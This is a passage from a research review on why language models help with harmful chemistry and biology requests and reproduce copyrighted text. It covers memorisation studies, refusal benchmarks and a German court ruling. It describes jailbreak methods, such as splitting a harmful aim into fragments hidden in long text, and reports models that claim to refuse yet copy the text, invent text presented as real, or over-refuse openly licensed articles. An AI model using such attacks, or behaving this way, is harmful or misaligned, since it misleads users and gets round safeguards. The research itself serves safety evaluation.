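### Chemistry and biology replies that judges will not score

Results for chemistry and biology can also be missing because some judge models refuse to assess the material. Zhou and colleagues sampled 20 requests about chemical or biological harm, but only 3 reached the final analysis. Fourteen of the other 17 were excluded after the judge returned empty replies.

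*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* reports low compliance with chemical and biological requests, between 0% and 7.5% for six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, declined to score 18 to 23 of the 300 replies from each version, and the percentages exclude them. Most of the unscored replies seem to concern chemistry and biology. HarmBench has 56 such requests, but the reported rates of 2.5% and 2.7% are only possible if the judge scored 40 replies in one case and 37 in the other, leaving 16 and 19 unscored.

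The skipped replies could be harmless refusals that mention something alarming, or the most dangerous replies. If all of them were harmful, the two rates would be 30% and 36%. Dahir avoided this problem by hand-labelling the 34 of 800 replies that the judge declined.

Other open models have done much worse on this subject. On the 20 chemical and biological prompts written for the *FlagEval Findings Report*, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a harmfulness score of 50%, compared with 5% for OpenAI's closed o3. Qwen3.5 was tested with different prompts and scorers, so we can't say how much safer it is than DeepSeek-V3.1. Neither set of results separates requests with a supplied passage from self-contained ones, so we also can't tell how much the context contributes to the failures.

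## Why models agree to reproduce protected text

To recite a protected text, a language model must accept the request and have memorised enough of the text. Post-training mostly determines whether it accepts, and pretraining mostly determines what it has memorised. The three small models that Zhang tested refused at most 10% of copyright requests, but this does not show that they could recite any protected text.

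### Willingness and ability

Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, compared seven chat models on 20 best-selling books under copyright and 20 popular public-domain books. Their 1,147 prompts asked for text such as a full first chapter or the rest of a quotation, and some used simple tricks to get round a refusal. A program searched the replies for stretches of the original longer than 160 characters, a threshold taken from German copyright law, and allowed for single-word differences. The researchers also labelled at least 260 replies by hand for each model and each set of books. The table shows five of the models.

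| Model | Refused (protected books) | Invented the text (protected books) | Recited over 160 characters (protected books) | Recited over 160 characters (public-domain books) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.1% | 30.7% | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.0% | 61.2% | 8.3% | 19.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.0% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| OpenGPT-X 7B | 4.4% | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

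Vicuna and Llama 2 recited protected books about equally often, although Llama 2 refused 44% of the time and Vicuna never did. A scorer that checks only for recited text, like HarmBench's, would rate them about the same. Alpaca also never refused, but it reproduced an average of only 4 characters per protected book, compared with Vicuna's 522. Vicuna and Alpaca are both based on Meta's first Llama models, which were trained on the same collection of books. Vicuna is nearly twice as large, which probably explains part of the difference, but their post-training also differed.

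The public-domain books give a rough idea of what a model could recite if it never refused. GPT-4 recited them eight times as often as protected ones, so its low rate on protected books is mostly due to refusal. This comparison can mislead because old classics appear more often in training data, and models memorise them better. Alpaca, for example, never refused, yet both it and GPT-4 reproduced about 2% as much text from protected books as from public-domain ones. Mueller and colleagues think Alpaca's small memory held little except very popular public-domain texts.

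Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, separated a model's willingness to reproduce protected text from its ability to do so. They trained a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the internal activity of two models into features and identifies those that only one model has, to compare OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained further. One feature found only in GPT-oss-20b controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model tried to produce protected text but usually made the text up. Suppression also made the replies much less coherent, so some of the invention may be a side effect, but removing a refusal clearly does not supply the missing text.

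### How much of a book a model has memorised

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured ability without willingness getting in the way. They tested 14 models on 200 books and used only models that continue a given text, not chatbots that reply to a request. For each 100-token stretch of a book, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

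p = P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token given everything before it. The formula multiplies 50 of these, so p is tiny unless each one is close to 100%. Even at 90% per token, p is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a stretch as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated this calculation every ten characters through the book.

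The next table shows the share of two books that falls within passages each model would reproduce at least 1% or at least 50% of the time. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta over its training data. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% |
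|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Given only the first few words of chapter one, Llama 3.1 70B could write out a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book. But at the 0.1% threshold, even the two large Llama models had memorised less than 2% of most of the 200 books. An average across books hides these extremes. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the full collection of nearly 200,000 books, but essentially all of *1984*.

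To check that the method was not picking up lucky guesses, the team ran it on books published after the Llama models were trained. The method found only copyright notices and famous quotations, which appear in many other places.

Size affects how much text a model memorises, but it is not the only factor. Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B but had memorised far less of *Harry Potter*. The effect of size is clearer within one generation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, while the 8-billion-parameter version could reproduce only a small part of it. The chat version of that smaller model, which seldom refused copyright requests in Zhang's test, therefore probably invented much of what it wrote.

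These measurements support Mazeika and colleagues' explanation for why copyright failures rise with model size in HarmBench. Mueller and colleagues also found that larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna reproduced more text from both protected and public-domain books. There is little evidence that larger models are more willing to reproduce text, and some evidence that they are less willing. When users pasted in a text and asked the model to repeat it, Llama 3 70B refused 22% of the time and Llama 3 8B refused 11% of the time.

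A developer who trains only a small model may therefore get a reassuring copyright score, when the same post-training recipe would give a much worse one on a larger model. The choice of test works also matters, because models are more likely to have memorised famous books than obscure ones.

### Few copyright examples in refusal data

The simplest explanation for why models agree to reproduce protected text is that their post-training includes few refusals of copyright requests. The evidence is indirect because the post-training data for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are not public, so outsiders cannot count the examples. Del Pinal and colleagues suspected a similar shortage in their own training prompts, but they did not test this by adding more such examples.

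General safety training does not seem to carry over well to copyright requests. In Zhang's test, Llama 3.1 8B refused most standard harmful requests but few copyright ones. The gap should be smaller if learning to refuse requests for weapons or malware also taught a model to refuse requests for lyrics. The feature in GPT-oss-20b also suggests this, since it controls copyright refusals in particular and the Qwen3 model has no equivalent. However, Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know whether the feature came from deliberate training.

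Alpaca and Vicuna never refused, and nobody had designed their training examples to teach copyright refusals. Alpaca's developers trained it to imitate an older OpenAI model, and Vicuna's developers trained it on chatbot conversations that people had shared online. Their failure to refuse is weaker evidence than the Llama 3.1 result, because neither model had much safety training of any kind.

OpenAI's models show that a developer can change this behaviour within months. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, the text reproduced per protected book fell from 3,324 characters to 775, while the text reproduced per public-domain book rose from 23,198 to 33,034, so the model could still recite. The June version often started a protected passage and suddenly stopped, which suggests an output filter. The November version rarely did this, so training is a more likely cause of the drop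 than filtering, though OpenAI has not published the details.

Refusal rates also vary widely between large models. *RECAP* (2025) reports refusal rates of 1.6% for DeepSeek-V3, 2.9% for GPT-4.1, 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96.2% for Claude 3.7 when the models were asked directly to continue a passage from a copyrighted book.

All four models are large and capable, so the spread probably reflects developers' choices about training and filtering more than differences in ability. A company's choices can also change over time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 refused 96% of Mueller and colleagues' requests about protected books in late 2023, although that study used different prompts.

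### Requests without harmful words

Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that models refuse partly on the basis of wording. If so, models are likely to comply with copyright requests more readily than with other harmful requests.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten models that could fetch web pages. They gave the models 296 HarmBench requests, each with the address of a page that would help to fulfil it. When the requests were in English, the models opened the page for 88.2% of copyright requests, 45.1% of misinformation requests, 27.9% of chemical and biological requests and 8.2% of harassment requests.

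The contrast is sharpest for the two larger open-weight models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. On average, they fetched the page for 33.1% of all requests, but for 11.6% excluding copyright requests. These figures imply a rate of about 91% for copyright requests. In a separate test, four closed models received no address and had to decide whether to look something up. Their average rate was 14.9% with copyright requests and 1.6% without them.

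Once a model has opened a page of lyrics, it can copy them without having memorised them. This includes small models that would otherwise invent the lyrics. A model could still read the page and decline to reproduce it.

The comparison does not show that wording is the reason, because copyright requests also differ from the others in subject, and a model may have learned to treat copying as less serious than violence or fraud. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested wording more directly, using 43,200 queries in which a user supplies a passage from a book, film script, news article or software manual and asks the model to repeat it, extract part of it, paraphrase it or translate it. Adding the word "copyrighted" to the request made GPT-4 Turbo reproduce somewhat less of the text, although an explicit warning had a larger effect.

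GPT-4 Turbo refused 53.3% of requests to repeat a passage, 4.7% of requests to extract part of it and none of the requests to paraphrase it. The passages had the same copyright status in every case, so the refusals depended largely on the type of request. Some of this difference may be sensible, since extracting one sentence is usually less of a problem than copying a page.

### Weak knowledge of which works are protected

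Refusing the right requests requires some idea of which works are under copyright. Models often get this wrong. GPT-4 sometimes gave the correct publication date of a public-domain book and still claimed that the book was protected. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, a study of how models handle sensitive text, found GPT models citing copyright when they declined to repeat Wikipedia articles, which carry an open licence. (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) counts these refusals as overly cautious.)

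Those mistakes are over-refusals, but a model that can't tell which texts are protected could also be too permissive. If so, it should copy less when the prompt says a text is protected. Xu, Li and colleagues tested this by presenting each passage with its original copyright notice, with the words "All Rights Reserved", or with no notice. Only GPT-4 Turbo copied noticeably less when a notice was included, while the other five models behaved almost the same in all three conditions. Across the benchmark, the five open-weight models refused between 0% and 22% of requests to repeat a passage.

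Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, ran a similar test on 12 vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They used 50,000 pairs of requests and images of protected text. Without a notice, the eight open-weight models refused between 1.9% and 11.1% of requests to repeat the text, while GPT-4o refused 90.7%. Gemini 2.0 refused just 0.09%. (The researchers write that five models fell below 2%, but their results table shows only Gemini 2.0 and Janus-Pro 7B.)

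They also built CopyGuard, a program that looks for a copyright notice and, if there is none, searches the web for the source. It then checks whether the request would involve copying. If it finds a problem, it sends the model a reminder that explains the risk and suggests an alternative, such as a summary. The table gives average refusal rates over requests to repeat, extract, paraphrase and translate text.

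| Model | No notice | Original notice added as text | No notice, with CopyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.5% | 3.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 4.0% | 3.9% | 61.5% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 2.9% | 3.7% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 4.6% | 6.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 6.7% | 28.2% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 72.6% | 76.8% |

Adding a notice that the text is protected made almost no difference for the open-weight models in the table. Refusals rose by 50 points or more with CopyGuard's reminder, which also explains why the request is a problem and what to do instead. Missing information about copyright status is therefore not the main obstacle when the text is in the prompt. These models appear not to have learned that copyright status should affect their answer.

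Knowing a work's copyright status probably matters more when a user asks for the work by title, because the prompt then contains no copyright notice. It also matters for retraining. Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that models they fine-tuned to be more aware of copyright still could not judge a work's current status and often rejected any material they were given.

Both benchmarks are limited as tests of harmful behaviour because the user already has the text, and repeating it gives them nothing new. Someone who asks for a translation of a news article may also have a good reason. A low refusal rate here is therefore less worrying than the same rate on requests for a whole book. The results are more useful as evidence of what influences models' responses.

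### Training that rewards following instructions

Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks, as fully as possible. Mueller and colleagues deliberately put this training in conflict with copyright by writing prompts that asked for as much of the original text as the model could give. A model with no strong reason to refuse will treat such a request like any other.

The high rates of invention are good evidence that this training contributes. A model that had never learned about copyright could still reply that it did not remember the passage, but Alpaca and Vicuna made up the text in more than 60% of their replies about protected books and presented it as real. They had learned to produce the expected kind of answer whether or not they knew the correct one. They also often invented text for public-domain books (52% for Alpaca and 34% for Vicuna), where copyright was not an issue.

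Training taught some models to mention copyright but not to reliably withhold protected text, so they sometimes refuse a request and fulfill it in the same reply. In one example from Xu, Li and colleagues, a model said it could not repeat a passage because it might be copyrighted, offered to write an original story instead, and then produced text that closely matched the passage. Mueller and colleagues found that in about 3% of replies in a small sample, GPT-4 claimed to refuse but still included a long stretch of the protected text.

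A more capable successor can refuse less often than the model it replaces. LLaVA-NeXT 13B refused 5.8% of requests to repeat protected text, compared with 10.4% for the older LLaVA-1.5 13B. The newer model also reproduced much more of the text. Better reading of text in images could explain the extra copying, but it would less easily explain the drop in refusals.

None of these studies varied the amount of instruction-following data while keeping the number of copyright refusals fixed, so it is hard to say how much of the problem this training causes. The training can also be part of the remedy, because a model that follows instructions will often follow an instruction not to copy. Xu, Li and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo not to carry out requests involving copyrighted content and repeated the warning ten times. The warning, together with the word "copyrighted" in the request, brought the overlap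 between the model's replies and the original text below 40%, which is still far from a refusal. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave out such a warning, but a refusal learned in post-training comes with the model.

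## Why models help with harmful chemistry and biology requests made in context

A harmful request made in context can look ordinary. The instruction may only ask the model to rewrite a method as a checklist for a beginner. The passage it supplies may not stand out, because papers about dangerous organisms use the same dry language as papers about harmless ones.

To refuse a harmful request made in context, the model has to infer what following the instruction would produce and then decide whether to produce it. When a request is harmful on its own, the first step is easy because the user names what they want.

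Post-training may teach a model not to judge whether a request made in context is harmful. Most refusal examples are probably short requests that state a harmful aim outright. Examples with a pasted document usually ask for a summary, an edit or an answer, and the example response supplies it. A model trained on both could learn to treat any request with a document as an ordinary task. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies below counted how many refusal examples include a document. Alternatively, the model may react mainly to alarming words or fail to infer what the user wants, or the request may be one that a legitimate chemist could make.

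### What a few lines of safety principles change

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after SFT but before preference optimisation. They sent it the HarmBench requests under three conditions. In the first, they added nothing. In the second, they put four principles before the request, telling the model to be harmless, honest and safe and to refuse harmful requests. In the third, the principles told it to be harmful, deceptive and unsafe and to comply with harmful requests.

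| Principles before the request | ASR, standard | ASR, contextual | Contextual failures, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% ± 1.6 | 27.2% ± 9.9 | 22 |
| Safety principles | 0.0% | 7.4% ± 5.6 | 6 |
| Harmful principles | 0.0% | 9.9% ± 6.8 | 8 |

(The paper gives the overall rate without principles as 10.0% in one table and 7.5% in another. Both figures fit 24 failures, out of 240 requests without copyright or 320 with it.)

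The drop from 27.2% to 7.4% is too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error do not overlap. The safety principles contain no information about any of the passages, so the model already had the information it needed to decline another 16 requests.

In the third condition, telling the model to be harmful reduced its failures almost as much as telling it to be safe, and the difference of two requests is too small to mean much. This makes it less certain that the model recognises the harm but does not act on it by default. Words such as "harmful" and "unsafe" may trigger trained refusals regardless of the instruction they appear in, or any list of principles may make this model more cautious. A neutral list, with rules about tone for example, would have helped to separate these explanations, but Bell and colleagues report no such condition for HarmBench.

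Their results on BBQ, a test of social bias, favour the first explanation, because there the model did follow bad principles. When they told it to rely on stereotypes, its accuracy on questions with no knowable answer fell from 25.7% to 4.5%. So the model can obey a harmful instruction, at least when the instruction does not mention harm.

Principles can also make a model too cautious. On BBQ, principles against stereotyping raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions to 92.4%, but accuracy on questions that the text did answer fell from 86.9% to 48.8% because the model kept replying that it could not tell. The safety principles may likewise have made the model refuse harmless work on supplied documents, but HarmBench can't measure this because it has no harmless requests.

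The results show that a short addition to the prompt could get the model to refuse these requests, but they do not show that the model had understood which passages were dangerous.

Bell and colleagues also trained the model to draft an answer, check the draft against any principles in the prompt, and revise it. Without principles, the retrained model still failed on 29.6% of contextual requests. With safety principles, it failed on 8.6%, one request more than the original model. Practice at checking answers did not help without principles in the prompt. These rates cover all contextual requests, not just those about chemistry and biology. Bell and colleagues trained four other models, including versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3.8, but give HarmBench results only for Tülu 3.

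### When the model has to piece the aim together

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu and colleagues made the harmful aim harder to see. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, on subjects including chemistry, hacking and fraud, and used a language model to split each one into fragments. A separate model checked that no single fragment revealed the whole request and that the fragments together implied it. Fu and colleagues then scattered the fragments through text from old books and added a neutral question at the end, asking the model being tested to combine the information.

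They split each request in three ways. The simplest uses two fragments that add up to the request. Another uses three fragments that depend on one another in sequence. The hardest uses four fragments and requires the model to infer a link that none of them states. For comparison, they also inserted the whole request into the same text. The table shows the share of safe replies from OpenAI's two open-weight models, with the range across the three splits.

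| Model | Surrounding text | Request in full | Request in fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | None | 100% | 86–91% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 16,000 tokens | 100% | 59–76% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 64,000 tokens | 99% | 40–53% |
| GPT-oss-120b | None | 100% | 90–93% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 16,000 tokens | 99% | 48–67% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 64,000 tokens | 98% | 37–44% |

A judge model scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe, so a reply that gave partial help could still be labeled "safe". The true refusal rates are probably lower.

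Having to combine fragments had a limited effect on the GPT-oss models' safety until the surrounding text grew long. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave safe replies to only 29% to 40% of requests split into fragments, even with no surrounding text. Failures with little or no surrounding text matter for ordinary use because users usually paste in a few pages, not a book. Across all 15 models, safe replies to fragmented requests averaged 55% with no surrounding text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it.

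When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same ways, GPT-oss-20b worked out at least 95% of them at every length, so failure to assemble the fragments does not fully explain the models' responses.

Many of the failures came at the next step, when the model had to judge what it had assembled. Users can choose how much GPT-oss models reason before answering. Fu and colleagues sorted GPT-oss-20b's failures at 16,000 tokens by the content of its written reasoning.

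| Reasoning effort | Safe replies | Harm not recognised | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low reasoning effort, the model usually failed because it never identified the aim as harmful. More reasoning mostly fixed this, but replies in which the model saw a problem and went ahead anyway fell only by half. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, and Fu and colleagues caution that better recognition may not be the only reason for the improvement.

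Their experiment is a deliberate attack that requires the model to infer more than most HarmBench contextual requests do, since the instructions in those requests are often suspicious on their own. This may be why longer reasoning helped so much here, while Bell and colleagues' training in self-checking had no effect without principles.

### Tests on chemistry and biology

*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) tests four models built for scientific work and three general-purpose models, and gives separate results for HarmBench's contextual requests on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. The table also includes the paper's results for contextual requests about cybercrime.

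| Model | Type | ASR, chemistry and biology | ASR, cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | General, closed | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General, closed | 3.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | General, open-weight | 14.3% | 52.8% |
| Darwin 1.5 7B | Scientific | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| Galactica 120B | Scientific | 56.3% | 16.7% |
| FORGE-L | Scientific | 69.6% | 16.7% |
| SciGLM 6B | Scientific | 92.0% | 38.9% |

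All three general-purpose models did far better on chemistry and biology than on cybercrime, possibly because their developers put more effort into refusals about weapons. A model like Llama 4 Scout could therefore have a high overall contextual failure rate mostly because of other subjects.

The rates imply only about 28 chemistry and biology requests, so Llama 4 Scout's 14.3% amounts to four failures, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 31%. Neither the small sample nor the models' knowledge explains the scientific models' high rates. FORGE-L attempted most of the harmful tasks, even though it answered only 11.7% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology without worked examples. HarmBench also counts botched attempts, so some of these replies may have been useless to an attacker.

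*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests the same subjects without a supplied passage. The researchers began with substances and hazards that official regulations classify as dangerous, and added technical names and formulas that a layperson would not recognise. They inserted these terms into harmful request templates, some of them from AdvBench, and had GPT-4o mini write variations. They then ran each prompt through three small open-weight models and considered removing those that produced no harmful answers. The final set has 500 prompts in each of six subjects. GPT-5 judged whether each reply broke a detailed safety policy.

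DeepSeek-R1 broke the policy on 81.4% of biology prompts and 83.4% of chemistry prompts. Llama 3.3 70B did so on 40.8% and 54.0%, and GPT-5 on 10.8% and 12.2%. The filtering probably raises all of these rates, because it favours prompts that at least some models will answer.

Llama 4 Scout's rates were 48.8% for biology and 43.6% for chemistry, well above its 14.3% on HarmBench's contextual requests. The judges and prompts differ, but the gap suggests that a single technical sentence can be harder to refuse than a scientific request with a supplied passage.

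Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) allows a more direct comparison because it gives refusal rates for both SOSBench and question sets that the lab describes as explicitly harmful. It covers 18 models available by July 2025.

| Model | Explicit biology | SOSBench biology | Explicit chemistry | SOSBench chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 81.3% |
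| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.9% | 58.9% | 31.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 12.9% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.6% | 33.2% | 1.3% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 50.4% | 18.5% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 87.7% | 21.8% | 83.2% |

In biology, every model in the table refused the explicit questions more often than the technical prompts, which is expected if technical language hides the harm. In chemistry, every model except Llama 3.1 8B refused the technical prompts more often. Qwen2.5 72B refused only 1.3% of the explicit chemistry questions, so missing context cannot be the main reason for its failures there.

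However, the explicit chemistry questions may be less clearly harmful than their label implies. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 83.2% of the SOSBench chemistry prompts but only 21.8% of the explicit questions. A model that cautious would be unlikely to answer so many plainly dangerous requests, so a chemist might consider many of the explicit questions routine.

The two small models also fail differently. In Zhang's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both refused about 46% of HarmBench's contextual requests. Llama refuses most chemistry requests that come without a passage, so the passage seems to matter for Llama. Qwen refuses few chemistry requests with or without a passage, so its developers would first have to teach it to refuse harmful chemistry.

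Estimates for a single model can also vary a lot. Shanghai AI Lab tested a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, which refused 50.4% of SOSBench biology prompts and 61.0% of chemistry prompts. At most 49.6% of its biology replies and 39.0% of its chemistry replies could therefore have been harmful, about half the rates that Jiang and colleagues found. The model version, the judge and the settings could each explain part of the difference.

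Newer evaluations cover more recent models but provide less evidence about context. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update of the Shanghai report, evaluates ten newer models on persuasion. For biology, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on BioTIER, a set of prompts written by biosecurity specialists. Beam ranked second, refusing 64.6% of the 398 high-risk prompts, so most of the other models refused fewer than two-thirds.

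### How the explanations hold up

**Missing training examples.** The scientific models in *SciTrust 2.0* fit this explanation, since their developers concentrated on scientific knowledge. Scientific training may also weaken a model's existing refusals. BioMistral 7B, a biomedical model, violated the SOSBench policy on 90.2% of biology prompts, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that further training on specialist text weakened its earlier safety training. But these models lack safety training in general, so their results don't establish that a better-trained model needs contextual examples.

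In a closer test, Fu and colleagues examined two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by further training a Qwen model. The original gave safe replies to 72% of the requests that appeared in full and 34% of those in fragments. Both safety-trained versions reached 100% on full requests. On fragments, the version trained with the SafePATH method reached 82%, but the one trained on the STAR-1 dataset reached only 55%. So a model can learn to handle every openly stated request in a test and still fail on nearly half of the same requests when it has to infer them. Both versions also refused far more safe prompts than the original did (41% and 36%, up from 1.6%).

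This is good evidence that refusals carry over only partly from open requests to inferred ones. It does not prove that adding contextual refusals would close the gap, because neither comparison isolates their effect. A further hint for Olmo 3 is that some of its safety prompts come from WildGuard's training data, which may contain few contextual requests because WildGuard was not designed for them.

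**Reliance on keywords.** GPT-4.1's rate of harmful replies can be as low as 0% on AdvBench, but it broke the policy on 50.3% of SOSBench prompts. Many of those prompts were adapted from AdvBench templates by replacing familiar terms with technical ones. The change in wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Jiang and colleagues also filtered the prompts and used a different judge.

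*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) is closer to the case where a user supplies a document. It tests AI agents on routine biology tasks and on tasks that conceal a hazard, and reports that refusals depend on a request's wording rather than the underlying biology. An agent may refuse a task because of a flagged word and miss a hazard inside a protein structure file. But providers' filters blocked many of these requests before they reached the agents, so some of the reliance on wording comes from the filters, which a downloaded model does not have.

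Keywords cannot be the whole story, however, because the wording of some HarmBench contextual instructions is itself a warning sign.

**Failure to infer intent.** The results by reasoning effort support this explanation for requests whose aim is scattered or disguised. The explanation fits Bell and colleagues' experiment less well, because a few general principles removed most of the failures there without making the passages easier to understand. Both findings would make sense if models by default carry out a task on a document without checking whether the output would be harmful, and if a reminder or more time to reason can prompt them to check. Models would then fail more because nothing prompts them to check for harm than because they can't recognize it. This is still a conjecture, and the effect of the harmful principles suggests that the reminder may work partly through its vocabulary.

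**Uncertainty about who is asking.** A biosecurity researcher and an attacker can send the same document with the same instruction. HarmBench excludes most requests that people would make for good reasons, so this should explain little of Tülu 3's 27.2%. This uncertainty matters much more in tests of dual-use biology.

*RefusalBench* illustrates how much a request's stated purpose can matter. Its dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research setting. It also includes 15 prompts that models should refuse, which draw on the same database of high-risk material but state an explicit harmful goal, ask for usable procedures, and don't mention defence, diagnosis or treatment. A model that answers the dual-use prompts and refuses those 15 may be judging well, but anyone can claim a research purpose, and the model can't verify it.

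*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) separates topics according to who should get an answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts and varied their length, tone and directness so that a model could not do well by spotting alarming words. The set has 249 prompts on topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which a model should refuse to answer for any ordinary user. Another 149 concern research with a notable potential for misuse, and Marshall and colleagues would let models answer these for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are safe, and any model should answer them.

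Beam refused 62.9% of the catastrophic prompts and 67.3% of the research ones. The difference is within the margin of error, but if Beam's refusals depended on potential harm, it should have refused the catastrophic prompts clearly more often. Uncertainty about the user does not explain why it didn't, because the user's profession matters least for catastrophic prompts under Marshall and colleagues' scheme.

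## Whether copyright requests should be refused

Hardly anyone argues that a model should help with the chemistry and biology requests in HarmBench, but people disagree more about copyright requests. Some think reciting a protected text is a harm that any public model should refuse to cause. Others consider it a property dispute that shouldn't count toward a safety score. A third group thinks the duty belongs to whoever runs or prompts the model, not to the developer who released it. A developer who accepts the first view needs copyright refusals in its post-training data, while one who accepts the third could leave them out.

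### The arguments

OpenAI takes the first view for its own models. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants them to behave, puts respect for creators in the same group of rules as withholding instructions for chemical weapons (OpenAI, 2025). Both rules have the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses building on the models can turn them off.

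People can hold the second view and still think copying is wrong. Dahir left copyright out of SomaliBench as a matter of intellectual property, and there is some reason to treat it separately. A songwriter whose lyrics a model recites can sue and collect damages, but money can't undo a poisoning. Reciting a text also adds little harm when it is already easy to find online. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the document's 2024 version, distinguishes song lyrics, which are usually free to read online, from paywalled articles, although OpenAI gives both as examples under one rule. Reciting a paywalled article can do more harm because it gives away what the publisher is selling.

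These arguments are mostly about where to report copyright results, not what the model should do. A developer can leave copyright out of its safety average and still train the model to decline to recite long copyrighted passages. The HELM results also support separate reporting, because how a model handles plainly harmful requests is a poor guide to how it handles copyright requests.

The third view appeals to developers of open models because they cannot see how people use a model after downloading it. A music publisher could run the model on its own catalogue and have the right to use the output, but a refusal learned in training would interfere with that use. A company that puts the same model in a public chatbot can add its own filter for lyrics.

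### The Munich ruling on memorised lyrics

A German court has rejected one version of the third view. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine popular German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

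The prompts were as plain as HarmBench's. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that asking for the lyrics or the chorus of a named song was enough to get them. Some replies contained invented passages, mostly at the beginning or end, but the songs were still recognisable. OpenAI argued that the output results from users' prompts and is outside its control. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains that the court held the operators liable because they control how the system works.

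It is harder to determine who controls the output of an open model. GEMA argued that OpenAI chose the training data, designed the training and configured the decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into words. The developer of a downloadable model also chooses the data and designs the training, but the person running the model controls the decoding. A court might divide responsibility between them, though the developer would struggle to show that it had no part in the output.

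According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was also convinced that the models contain the lyrics in reproducible form, and it treated this memorisation as a copy in its own right. On that reasoning, a model that always refused to recite a song would still contain an unlawful copy. This finding could matter even more to open developers, because publishing a model's parameters might then mean distributing copies to everyone who downloads them. The point about distribution is an inference, since the case concerned models that OpenAI runs itself.

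Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that, to comply, providers may need filters, licences, retraining or internal rules that restrict outputs. Without filters, the developer of an open model would have to rely mainly on licences, different training data and refusals.

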